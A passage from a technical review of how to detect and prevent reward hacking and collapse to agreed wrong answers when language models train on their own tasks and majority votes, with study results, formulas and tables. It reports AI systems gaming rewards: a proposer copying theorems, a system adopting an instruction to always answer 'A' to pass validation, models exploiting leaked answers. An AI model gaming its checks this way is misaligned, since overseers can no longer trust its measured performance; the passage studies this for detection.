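*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure usefulness more directly. For a task with a verified solution, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on that solution would change the solver. It does the same for reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. The proposer's reward is the cosine between the two directions, as long as the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. In the triangle example, the useful theorem could earn a higher reward than the one built from "or" statements, even if both have the same solve rate.

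For a small training step, the improvement on the reference problems is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. But a task can raise the inner product by having a larger gradient, so *CompassPlay* uses the cosine, which depends only on their directions.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on coding tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The table shows average accuracy late in training.

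| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 1 − s | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine with the reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The last two rows average three runs each. The improvement in coding is large compared with the variation between runs, but the improvement in mathematics is less certain. In mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty gave no advantage over giving it no reward, although there was only one run with no reward.

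The new reward was also exploitable. In a second experiment, on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean theorems, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference direction came from that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match this direction was to copy the theorem. At iteration 39, 77.5% of the eligible new theorems were exact copies except for their names, compared with 0.3% under the 1 − s reward. The compiler accepted these copies because renaming a theorem doesn't make it invalid.

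Multiplying the reward by the share of the wording that was new reduced exact copies to about 1%. The solver then proved as many targets in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150 it had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, so the benefit was mainly in speed, though each total comes from a single run.

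The correction compares only the symbols in the two theorems. A proposer could still restate the same theorem in different notation. The check for copies might miss this, because it mainly matched theorems that differed only in names or spacing.

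## How can the failure be seen during training when some correct answers are available?

When training rewards agreement, the reward rises whether the answers are right or wrong. Other routine measurements may not help either. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) describes a failure in which the model learns nothing while the loss stays finite and the gradients stay bounded, so only a test on held-out tasks reveals the problem. A few hundred correct answers, if they belong to the right tasks, are often enough to expose agreement on wrong answers.

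### The intrinsic-grounded gap

Pu and colleagues measure the failure with the intrinsic-grounded gap, which is the average agreement reward minus accuracy against checked answers. To compute it, developers sample a group of rollouts for each task that has a checked answer, calculate the agreement reward as in training, and score the same rollouts against the checked answer. They use these answers only to measure the gap, not to update the model.

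Suppose two checked tasks have 16 rollouts each, and each rollout's reward is the share of its group that gave the same answer. On the first task, 12 rollouts are right and four share a wrong answer, so the average reward is 0.63 and the accuracy is 0.75. On the second, two are right and 14 share a wrong answer, so the average reward is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.125. Across both tasks, the reward averages 0.70 and the accuracy 0.44, a gap of about 0.27.

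The gap on the easier task is −0.125, so a healthy model can score below zero, and a rise in the gap matters more than its level. The gap is easier to interpret with the all-or-nothing vote, where the average reward is the majority answer's share. That share can't be smaller than the right answer's, so the gap is zero when the majority is right and positive when it is wrong. He et al. plot the same two quantities as separate curves and treat their divergence as the sign of reward hacking.

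In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. A gap of 1 means the rollouts agree completely and are all wrong.

### How many checked tasks are enough?

Suppose developers test a model on 100 fresh checked tasks at one checkpoint and on another 100 at a later one, with one attempt per task. Accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.45. The standard error of the difference is

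√(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.069

The fall of 0.20 is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 0.65 to 0.60 would be less than one standard error, and about 1,700 tasks would be needed at each checkpoint for it to reach three. Extra rollouts reduce the noise within each task, but 16 rollouts on 100 tasks give less information than 1,600 separate tasks, because all 16 rollouts on a task share its difficulty.

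Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks gives a sharper comparison. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, use the formula

standard error = √((q − Δ²)/N)

where N is the number of tasks, Δ is the change in accuracy, and q is the share of tasks whose result changed in either direction. If 24 of 100 tasks go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, Δ is −0.20 and q is 0.28. The standard error is then 0.049, and the same fall of 0.20 is about four standard errors.

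### What a leaking gate revealed

Pu and colleagues used the gap to study a data gate that lets some bad tasks through. Valid tasks always passed, while a program that crashed or gave two different outputs passed with a probability called the leak. They rewarded the solver for agreement and gave the proposer no access to true outputs. They tried seven leak values from 0 to 1 and averaged the results from late in training.

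A leak of only 0.05 raised the gap on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668, so developers who watched only those problems would have missed the wider gap.

Held-out accuracy fell from 0.651 at a leak of 0.20 to 0.004 at a leak of 0.40. An average that also included easier problems and other kinds of task still looked good.

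| Model | In-domain accuracy | Mixed average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.14 | 0.313 |
| Trained with a strict gate | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| Trained with a leak of 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.329 |

The model in the last row had lost almost all its ability at the task it was training on, yet its mixed average was slightly higher than before training. If in-domain problems made up a third of the average, for example, their fall from 0.14 to 0.004 would lower it by less than 0.05, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.49 on everything else would raise it by more than that. The mixed average fell below its starting value only at a leak of 0.70. In-domain and other scores should therefore be reported separately, as should the per-problem results that benchmark averages hide.

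Developers need checked answers for some of the training tasks, because the reward goes wrong on those tasks first. They also need an in-domain probe, a set of similar tasks with checked answers that the model never trains on, with its results plotted separately.

The sweep compares separate runs with different leaks, so it doesn't show that the gap gives advance warning within a single run. The run with a leak of 0.05 had a large gap and still finished with good in-domain accuracy. Part of that gap may be an artefact of scoring. Pu and colleagues don't explain how they score accuracy on a leaked task with no valid output. If they count every answer to such a task as wrong, each one on which the rollouts agree adds to the gap, even if the model does well on all the valid tasks. Calculating the gap on valid tasks alone would remove this ambiguity.

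A leak of 0.05 did almost no damage when it was constant from the start, but it may not always be harmless. Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a leak of 0.05. Its in-domain accuracy matched that of the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strictly gated run. With only one run of each kind, the difference between the two leaky runs could be chance, or 0.05 could be close to the point where training becomes unstable. A test every few hundred steps could easily have missed the start of the fall.

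Pu and colleagues also compare their result with a theorem by Rad and colleagues about noisy answer checkers. The theorem predicts that training becomes harmful when Youden's index, the rate at which a checker accepts good items minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, is negative. The leaking gate's index is 1 minus the leak, and in-domain accuracy had already collapsed at an index of 0.6. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback between the tasks and the proposer. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns errors in judging answers, while the gate makes errors in choosing which tasks to admit.

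### What reward accuracy adds

Reward accuracy, which He and colleagues tracked in their long runs, compares the vote's rewards with an answer key's. For one prompt, it is 1 if the majority is right. If the majority is wrong, it is

1 − m − c

where m is the share of rollouts with the majority answer and c is the share with the right answer, the two groups that the vote misjudges.

| 16 rollouts | Gap under an all-or-nothing vote | Reward accuracy |
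|---|---|---|
| 10 right, 6 share a wrong answer | 0 | 100% |
| 4 share a wrong answer, 2 right, 10 all different | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| 14 share a wrong answer, 2 right | 0.75 | 0% |
| All 16 share a wrong answer | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, reward accuracy looks fairly good even though the majority answer is wrong, because most of the wrong answers are scattered. In the third row, reward accuracy is already zero, though the gap can still grow. Developers can avoid misreading reward accuracy by also recording label accuracy, the share of prompts on which the majority answer is right.

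### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues use collapse as a test for choosing models. Some models gain much more than others from ordinary reinforcement learning with real answers, and finding out which usually requires running the full training. The researchers instead train each model on its own majority votes and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. In a batch of 64 prompts, a single correct majority keeps reward accuracy above 1.5%, so accuracy falls below 1% only when every majority in the batch is wrong.

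In the comparison of seven models described earlier, the models that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with real answers. They collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The collapse step predicted the gains on AIME 2024 at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts and its chance in a single attempt. On multiple-choice questions, that alternative also counts lucky guesses as solutions.

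The seven steps fall into two clusters, with none between 22 and 112. A measure that could only separate weak models from strong ones would still correlate well with the gains, so the correlation is little evidence that the measure can rank models of similar strength, which is usually harder.

He et al. estimate that the test uses 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed for full training. Both figures assume eight responses of 7,000 tokens per prompt. The 1.19 billion figure also assumes 32 prompts per step, but their default is 64. At that setting, the test would use 2.8 times fewer tokens than full training.

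The saving also varies between models. At 32 prompts per step, the model that collapsed at step 14 had trained on 448 questions, less than 3% of a full pass, while the one that collapsed at step 195 had trained on 6,240, or about 37%. The test therefore requires the least training for the models that developers would reject. A model that doesn't collapse during the run, such as the distilled DeepSeek model on DAPO, gets no score.

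He and colleagues list the Model Collapse Step as requiring no correct answers, but their own definition contradicts this. The step is defined by reward accuracy dropping below 1%, which can't be measured without an answer key, even though the training itself needs no answers. Another signal might mark the same step without answers, but it would be a different measure and would need its own test of whether it predicts the gains.

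A small answer key would probably be enough. If the majority answer is wrong on all of 300 randomly chosen problems, the share of all problems where it is right is very likely below 1%. This would make the test practical in subjects where people can check a few hundred answers but not 17,000.

The collapse step is too late to stop training, because the votes are almost entirely wrong by then. Falling label accuracy or a rising gap would give developers a chance to keep an earlier checkpoint.

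### Choosing the checked tasks

A probe that is easier than the training tasks can miss the failure. In *AERO* (2026), a model wrote its own reasoning tasks and moved to harder ones over five rounds. By the last round, majority voting gave the right answer on only 35% of the tasks. A probe made of simpler problems, on which the majority was nearly always right, would not have shown this.

Rising agreement isn't a reliable warning by itself. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), two Qwen mathematics models labelled a pool of questions over three iterations, moving to harder ones each time. The models' attempts agreed more often with each iteration, and their pseudo-labels also became more accurate. Checked answers are needed to tell whether a model is improving like this or settling on its mistakes.

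A fixed probe can also become irrelevant as the proposer's tasks move to a different subject. Wolf and colleagues' task writer ended up producing mostly sorting problems, so a probe covering general programming would have had little to do with what the solver was practising.

*Learning What to Practice* avoids this by checking the self-written questions directly. For 200 of these questions, a stronger model proposed answers, and people verified and corrected them. Label accuracy fell by 18 points over five rounds, which is about four standard errors for samples of that size. In a similar run, the average benchmark score fell by only half a point between the third and fifth rounds. The comparison is approximate because that run filtered its questions more strictly, but such a small drop would be unlikely to alert anyone.

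A drop in accuracy on fresh questions could mean that the solver got worse or that the questions got harder. Running an earlier checkpoint on the same questions can separate the two. If the earlier checkpoint also gets them wrong, the questions are harder, and if it does better than the current one, training has made the solver worse. A fixed in-domain probe also helps, because its difficulty never changes.

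Contamination makes a probe less sensitive. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 probe questions. If its accuracy on the other 70 falls from 0.50 to 0.20, its accuracy on the whole probe falls only from 0.65 to 0.44. The proposer shouldn't see the probe, because it may copy the questions into the training pool, as *CompassPlay*'s proposer copied the theorems in its prompt.

### Using the same answers too often

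Even a clean probe becomes less useful if developers use it for many decisions. *Learning What to Practice* used the same 600 labelled questions to tune its settings and to choose the best checkpoint of each run. With 600 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 1.9 points. If seven checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.5 points better than it was. The real effect would be smaller because the checkpoints answered the same questions, so their errors partly overlap. The reported results come from nine separate benchmarks, so they avoid this selection effect.

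*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from data-analysis systems that did not use reinforcement learning. The developers had used their validation set repeatedly, and before the final test they removed a contaminated word list from one system. Five of the six systems then scored lower on the test than on validation, by as much as 0.200. Removing the word list can't explain the lower scores of the unchanged systems. Overuse of the validation set could explain them, but the test questions may also have been harder.

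The more often developers check whether to stop training, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Yin and colleagues address this with a test that allows for repeated checks. Their systems improve by rewriting prompts and written instructions, and the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, the test compares a proposed version with the current one on every validation task. The result X is +1 if the new version fixes a task, −1 if it breaks one, and 0 otherwise. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it, task by task, by

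1 + λ(ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain that would justify another round, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, an unchanged task multiplies the stake by 1.005, a fixed task by 0.505 and a broken one by 1.505. If all 200 tasks in a round are unchanged, the stake grows by a factor of 2.7, and it reaches 20 after about three such rounds.

While worthwhile gains continue, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it. The full method opens a new stake every round, so that early gains don't delay the detection of a later stall, and stops training when any stake reaches 20. It then guarantees at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm. On one question-answering benchmark, the method stopped training after four rounds instead of 40, and the version it chose scored 82.4% on new questions,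 compared with 82.0% for the full run.

A system can exploit a probe even when the probe's answer key is entirely correct. In one experiment's full run on a mathematics benchmark with 18 validation questions, the system adopted an instruction in round 16 to answer "A" without reasoning. Validation accuracy jumped because so many of the correct answers were A. A probe should therefore have varied correct answers, and its report should include the score that a constant answer would get.

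The stopping rule had triggered in round 8, but only because progress had stalled. If the system had found the trick while it was still improving, the jump in accuracy would have looked like a reason to continue. The rule's guarantee accounts for repeated checks, but the rule can't detect a version of the system that has learned the quirks of the validation set.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Amazon that detected a problem of this kind. Over four rounds, AI agents proposed and tried ways to train a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning contest. An internal test score guided them, and the contest's leaderboard provided an outside measure.

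| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents pushed the internal score up by training heavily on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness. The leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents reduced the weight on those puzzles, the internal score on the puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system then changed its instructions for round 4 to ask for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score.

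Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system. But its fixed instructions already said that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a difference between the two scores was a signal to recalibrate, so the system was applying a principle that people had supplied. The evidence comes from a single campaign, and the final gain of 0.01 is small, given that random variation between runs had already made small internal gains unreliable. The system also consulted the public leaderboard after every round, which made the outside score part of the search.

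## Can the failure be seen without any correct answers?

Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts answer 8 and the other two answer 10. The majority's share, the entropy of the answers and the average reward are the same whether the correct answer is 8 or 10, so no threshold on such a statistic can separate a correct consensus from a wrong one.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limit matters in practice. They asked four open models trivia and science questions, and separated the errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples from those that varied. They tried to detect both kinds with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

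Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. The scores below 0.5 are partly a result of how the errors were selected, because repeated errors by definition don't vary, while some right answers do.

Larger models don't remove the problem. On the science questions, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common. But different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model could therefore expose many false majorities, although developers training the strongest available model may not have a suitable one.

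If there is only one model, the remaining evidence is how its votes change during training, how its answers to different prompts compare, and what it computes while producing an answer.

### Reward, entropy and length

A simultaneous jump in agreement reward and KL divergence may be one warning sign. Both jumped when Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run collapsed. A version of their paper that covers only Qwen2.5-Math-7B describes a similar collapse on MATH-12K after more than two passes through the data.

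A rough calculation shows why a constant answer should produce a visible jump. If an answer starts with a share p of the rollouts, making it unanimous requires a KL divergence of at least −ln p per response. That minimum is 0.92 for an answer that starts at 40%, but 6.9 for the answer "1" if it starts at 0.1% on a typical problem. The jump can expose a constant answer, but it comes too late to prevent the damage. Lock-in on individual questions can raise both curves gradually, as healthy training does.

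In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics prompts that contained the answer, disguised as a problem number, and another on prompts without the leak. KL divergence and reasoning length changed in similar ways in both models, so neither revealed that the first model was exploiting the leak.

How fast the majority's share grows is also hard to interpret. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 questions, once using majority votes as the answers and once using the real answers. The majority's share grew much faster with votes, and accuracy levelled off at about step 125, after the share had reached its ceiling. They conclude that voting favours consistent wrong answers. But accuracy would level off at this point even if the majorities were right, because unanimous groups produce no updates.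 Developers without an answer key also can't do a training run with real answers to compare growth rates.

Entropy can fall whether training is succeeding or failing. He et al. found that voting lowers entropy faster than training on real answers does, including while accuracy is improving. Entropy can also rise after the model collapses to a constant answer, as it did in the DAPO run.

If the entropy of the words rises while the final answers increasingly agree, that is a more specific warning than either change alone. It still isn't conclusive, because Wilson and colleagues saw entropy rise in a run whose updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real answers.

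Tracking response length helps detect the failure mainly when the reward is based on confidence, since such rewards can lead to very short or repetitive responses. When the reward is based on a majority vote, a steady length does not rule out failure.

### Answers that stop depending on the question

If a model gives every problem the same answer, its rollouts agree across prompts as well as within them. A simple test could compare two numbers:

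- Within-prompt agreement is the chance that two rollouts for the same prompt give the same answer.
- Cross-prompt agreement is the chance that two rollouts for different prompts give the same answer.

The test needs no extra sampling because voting already collects these answers. The test is a proposal, since none of the studies discussed here tried it in this form on a language model trained with votes.

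For example, suppose each prompt has its own favourite answer, and 0 is the only answer that appears on more than one prompt.

| Answers to each prompt | Within-prompt agreement | Cross-prompt agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% its own favourite, 30% zero | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 100% its own favourite | 1 | 0 |
| 20% its own favourite, 80% zero | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 100% zero | 1 | 1 |

The reward already tracks within-prompt agreement, which is 1 both when every prompt has settled on its own answer and when every answer is 0. Cross-prompt agreement separates the two cases by measuring how often different prompts get the same answer. It can therefore detect a constant answer, but it can't detect lock-in because it doesn't show whether each prompt's most common answer is correct.

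The normal level of cross-prompt agreement depends on the questions. On multiple-choice questions with four equally common answers, a perfect solver would have an agreement of 0.25. Agreement can also rise during healthy training, as the solver replaces scattered wrong answers with right answers that several problems share. It may also rise without any fault in the solver if the proposer starts writing near-copies of one task. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of unlabelled prompts would avoid this last problem.

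Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, used a related measure in a simplified model of voting on yes-or-no problems. It is 0 when the preferred answers split evenly between yes and no, and 1 when every problem has the same preferred answer. In this model, each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems also share one, which represents something like a general preference for "yes". With more problems, each one settles more slowly, and the shared preference has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

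N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. This offers an explanation for He and colleagues' finding that small sets of questions were safer than large ones.

In one set of Ding's simulations near the critical number, the measure showed within about 100 passes through the data whether a run would collapse, and it hardly changed after that. If language models behave similarly, developers should look for shared answers early, while many questions are still undecided.

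An even spread of answers doesn't guarantee that the model is solving the problems. Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An added reward kept the two answers equally common overall, but the network still followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy fell to chance. Similarly, a language model that always answered with the first number in the question would have low cross-prompt agreement without solving the problems.

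Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, tested whether a model's reasoning still depended on its prompt. They trained models on tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and web shopping, with rewards from the environment instead of votes. They used an identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety for a given prompt, and I(X; Z) is how much information the reasoning carries about its prompt. Entropy monitoring usually tracks H(Z | X), which can stay high while the model reuses the same few templates for every prompt.

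To estimate I(X; Z), the mutual information between prompts and reasoning, the researchers calculated how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. They then checked whether the prompt that produced it gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, random guessing would pick the right prompt 1.6% of the time. In training without their countermeasure, the measured success rate fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high.

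Across runs, the best measure of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, while correlations for entropy measures ranged from −0.14 to −0.11. Since 0.39 is modest, a low reading is a reason to inspect the responses but doesn't prove failure.

For agreement rewards, developers would need to check the final answer separately from the reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B's response to the sucrose question contained the right calculation before its answer of 0, so a program could easily have matched the response to its prompt. Comparing final answers across questions would have shown that the model was answering 0 to others too.

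### Flip rate and the extinction window

The flip rate measures how often a question's majority answer changes. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, define it for one question as

flip rate = (number of changes of winner in the last W votes) / W

They use W = 5. If the winners of six successive votes are 12, 12, 8, 12, 8 and 8, the winner changed in three of the last five votes, so the flip rate is 0.6. For a whole batch, they use the share of questions whose winner changed since the previous step.

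They also use "match rate" in two senses. In their introduction, it is the share of questions on which the majority answer is correct, which requires an answer key. In their method, it is the share of rollouts that match the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Lin and colleagues trained three models on the questions from four mathematics benchmarks. On many questions, right and wrong answers competed for the majority early in training. They call this period the extinction window because the right answer often nearly disappeared after it.

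The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On questions that the model never learned or on which its accuracy fell sharply, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training but almost none in the final third. Right answers made up 41.1% of the model's samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the rate fell. On the AMC questions, the flip rate also fell before accuracy did.

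This is reasonable evidence that flip rate can change before accuracy does. Lin and colleagues' figures on how much damage voting causes are less convincing. Across three models and two benchmarks, they classify 21.6% of questions as degraded and 0.7% as learned. But a question counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so an improvement from 20% to 100% doesn't count. A fall from 90% to 65% also meets their conditions for both "degraded" and "stable always right".

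The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile. The model's accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on more than half the questions, and it almost never solved another 36% of them. Even if it answered all the remaining questions correctly, its final accuracy would be only about 31%. The reported score is 52.1%, which may come from an earlier checkpoint.

### What a falling flip rate can't show

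A falling flip rate can't distinguish healthy convergence from false convergence. If a question's votes go 8, 12, 8, 12, 12, 12, the flip rate falls the same way whether 12 is right or wrong. A question that the model gets confidently wrong from the start may have a flip rate of zero throughout.

Lin and colleagues try to address this problem by recording whether a question's flip rate has ever exceeded 0.3, which takes at least two changes in five votes. They say this record distinguishes questions that are settling on the right answer from those on which a wrong answer is taking over. But another part of their method lowers the reward on questions that have never been contested, because they may be stuck on a wrong answer. The method therefore treats the same history as a good sign in one part and a warning in another. The record can still help developers who have a few checked answers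 choose which questions to check.

The flip rate also depends on the number of rollouts per question, so flip rates are comparable only when that number is the same. Suppose a model that isn't changing gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With random tie-breaking, chance alone produces a flip rate of about 0.41 with eight rollouts per question, but only about 0.10 with 64.

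A question also needs several votes before it has a useful flip rate. Lin and colleagues made 30 or 60 passes through their questions, but accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run started to fall before the model had seen any question twice. Self-play has the same problem when the proposer keeps writing new tasks. Developers could instead have the model vote repeatedly on a fixed set of unlabelled questions, but they might then miss a failure confined to the new tasks.

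### Acting on the flip rate

Lin and colleagues built a method called TTRL-Guard, which combines three changes to training:

- *Reward scaling* multiplies the reward by 1 − 0.5 × the flip rate, so a flip rate of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.7. Some questions with large majorities get a further reduction.
- *Minority-preserving sampling* applies when the flip rate exceeds 0.3. It gives a small reward to any losing answer that appears in at least eight of 32 rollouts.
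- *Sparse updating* skips 70% of updates, within a limit, on questions that were once contested and now have an average majority share above 50%.

According to the paper's abstract, the scaling reduces rewards when the flip rate declines, but the formula reduces them when the flip rate is high. This slows training while no answer dominates, then restores most or all of the reward once one does. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor would have no effect under GRPO's usual formula, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. In the full method, the factor also multiplies the loss, so it changes the update.

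The other two changes can't identify the right answer either. A wrong minority answer can earn the small reward, and sparse updating slows training on right and wrong majorities alike.

The table shows average accuracy across the four benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary voting | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
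| Reward scaling only | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| Minority preservation only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| Sparse updating only | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| All three (TTRL-Guard) | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

Each change helped all three models on average. About two thirds of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gain over ordinary voting came from AIME 2025, whose 30 questions make up a quarter of the average. SCOPE, a rival method that also uses the model's confidence, did slightly better on the Llama model, at 29.6%. On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard reduced the Llama model's share of degraded questions from 53.8% to 24.0%.

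The method uses no correct answers during training, but choosing its settings may require some. Lin and colleagues measured how different settings affect accuracy on MATH-500, and they warn that settings tuned on one dataset may work badly on another. They found the method most useful when a model's starting accuracy is about 30% to 70%.

### Detectors built for other kinds of reward hacking

Some detectors use the model's internal activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once, and trained simple classifiers on these features to tell the hacking version of each model from the ordinary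 one. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates over the words of a response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

They tested the monitor on models trained with different proportions of hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. The F1 score combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and 1 is perfect.

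| Hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor worked on mixtures that its classifiers had not seen. The signal appeared early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. However, the classifiers learned to separate two fine-tuned models, so they may partly detect other differences between the two sets of training data.

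To catch false agreement, such a monitor would need activations that differ between right and wrong answers, and that keep differing as reinforcement learning changes the model. A model that calculates 68.4 and then writes 0 might show such a difference, but ordinary mistakes are harder to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers on internal activations with labelled answers. On questions from the same dataset, the classifiers scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on errors that varied, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors. Adding activations from a second model improved detection.

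TRACE, a detector developed by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, needs no access to the model's activations. It cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces an answer each time, and measures the average reward. If the model can earn the reward after very little reasoning, it may be using a shortcut. In one test with leaked mathematics answers, TRACE's F1 score was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning.

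This approach could work when the reward comes from a majority vote, because it uses the training reward and needs no answer key. It could flag a model that always answers 0, since that model would match the majority with almost no reasoning. But it could also flag a model that had become better at easy questions, and it might miss one that reached the same wrong answer through long reasoning. The experiments tested leaked answers and faulty checkers, not majority votes.

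Another approach is to forecast the problem before training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) predicts the first step at which at least half of a model's rollouts exploit a loophole. Its simulator tracks each prompt's chances of producing a correct response, a hack or something else. It learns from reference runs how each batch changes these chances, then simulates training with other settings.

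Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would start in a four-billion-parameter model under eight sets of training conditions. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs under the target conditions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. In all, they collected 325 coding runs. More rollouts per prompt made hacking start sooner, much as they sped up collapse in He and colleagues' experiments with votes.

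SimHack needs reference runs in which a program has already labelled the hacks. Labelling false agreement generally requires knowing which majority answers are wrong, although a program could count constant answers without an answer key. The simulator would probably also have to track different wrong answers separately, because only the most common one wins the vote. SimHack's reference and target runs used the same pool of prompts, so the results don't show that it could learn from a subject with known answers and make predictions for one without them.

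Ding's forecast needs no labelled hacks. It uses measurements of how strongly an update on one problem changes the starting network's answers to others. In the digit task, it correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of cases, but it usually underestimated the risk. One confident network appeared safe by the theory's measure, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Nobody has shown that the forecast works for a large language model.

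General-purpose language models can also look for hacks by reading responses. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) combined eleven datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows and tested six models as detectors on 5,021 responses, without extra training. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses. The four strongest models tested on all the sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the others.

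Even a 3.5% false-alarm rate is a problem when hacks are rare. If 1% of responses are hacks and the detector catches them all, only about 22% of its alarms will be correct.

None of the benchmark's six categories of hacking covers false agreement. They include tampering with tests, flattering the user and hiding misconduct, which usually leave evidence in a single transcript. A detector could flag a response that calculates 68.4 grams but answers 0, and it could identify a constant answer if given responses to several prompts at once. It could catch an ordinary mistake that every rollout repeats only by finding the error in the reasoning or solving the problem itself.

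## What keeps training away from the false solution?

Developers can filter the tasks, stop training early or change the reward. Most of these remedies make a unanimous wrong answer harder to reach, but such an answer would still earn full reward. That changes only if the reward depends on a reliable check of the answers.

### Filtering the tasks

In experiments by Pu and colleagues, a strict gate let a solver rewarded for agreement do almost as well as one rewarded for true outputs. Accuracy on Python problems like those in training was 67% with agreement and 71% with true outputs.

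One of the two gated runs with agreement rewards used a grounded proposer. This pairing had collapsed fastest without a gate, but with one it stayed stable in Python and reached 63% in the toy language. A proposer that gains from the solver's confident mistakes therefore doesn't cause collapse by itself, at least in runs of up to 700 steps. This makes invalid tasks a more likely cause of the ungated collapse.

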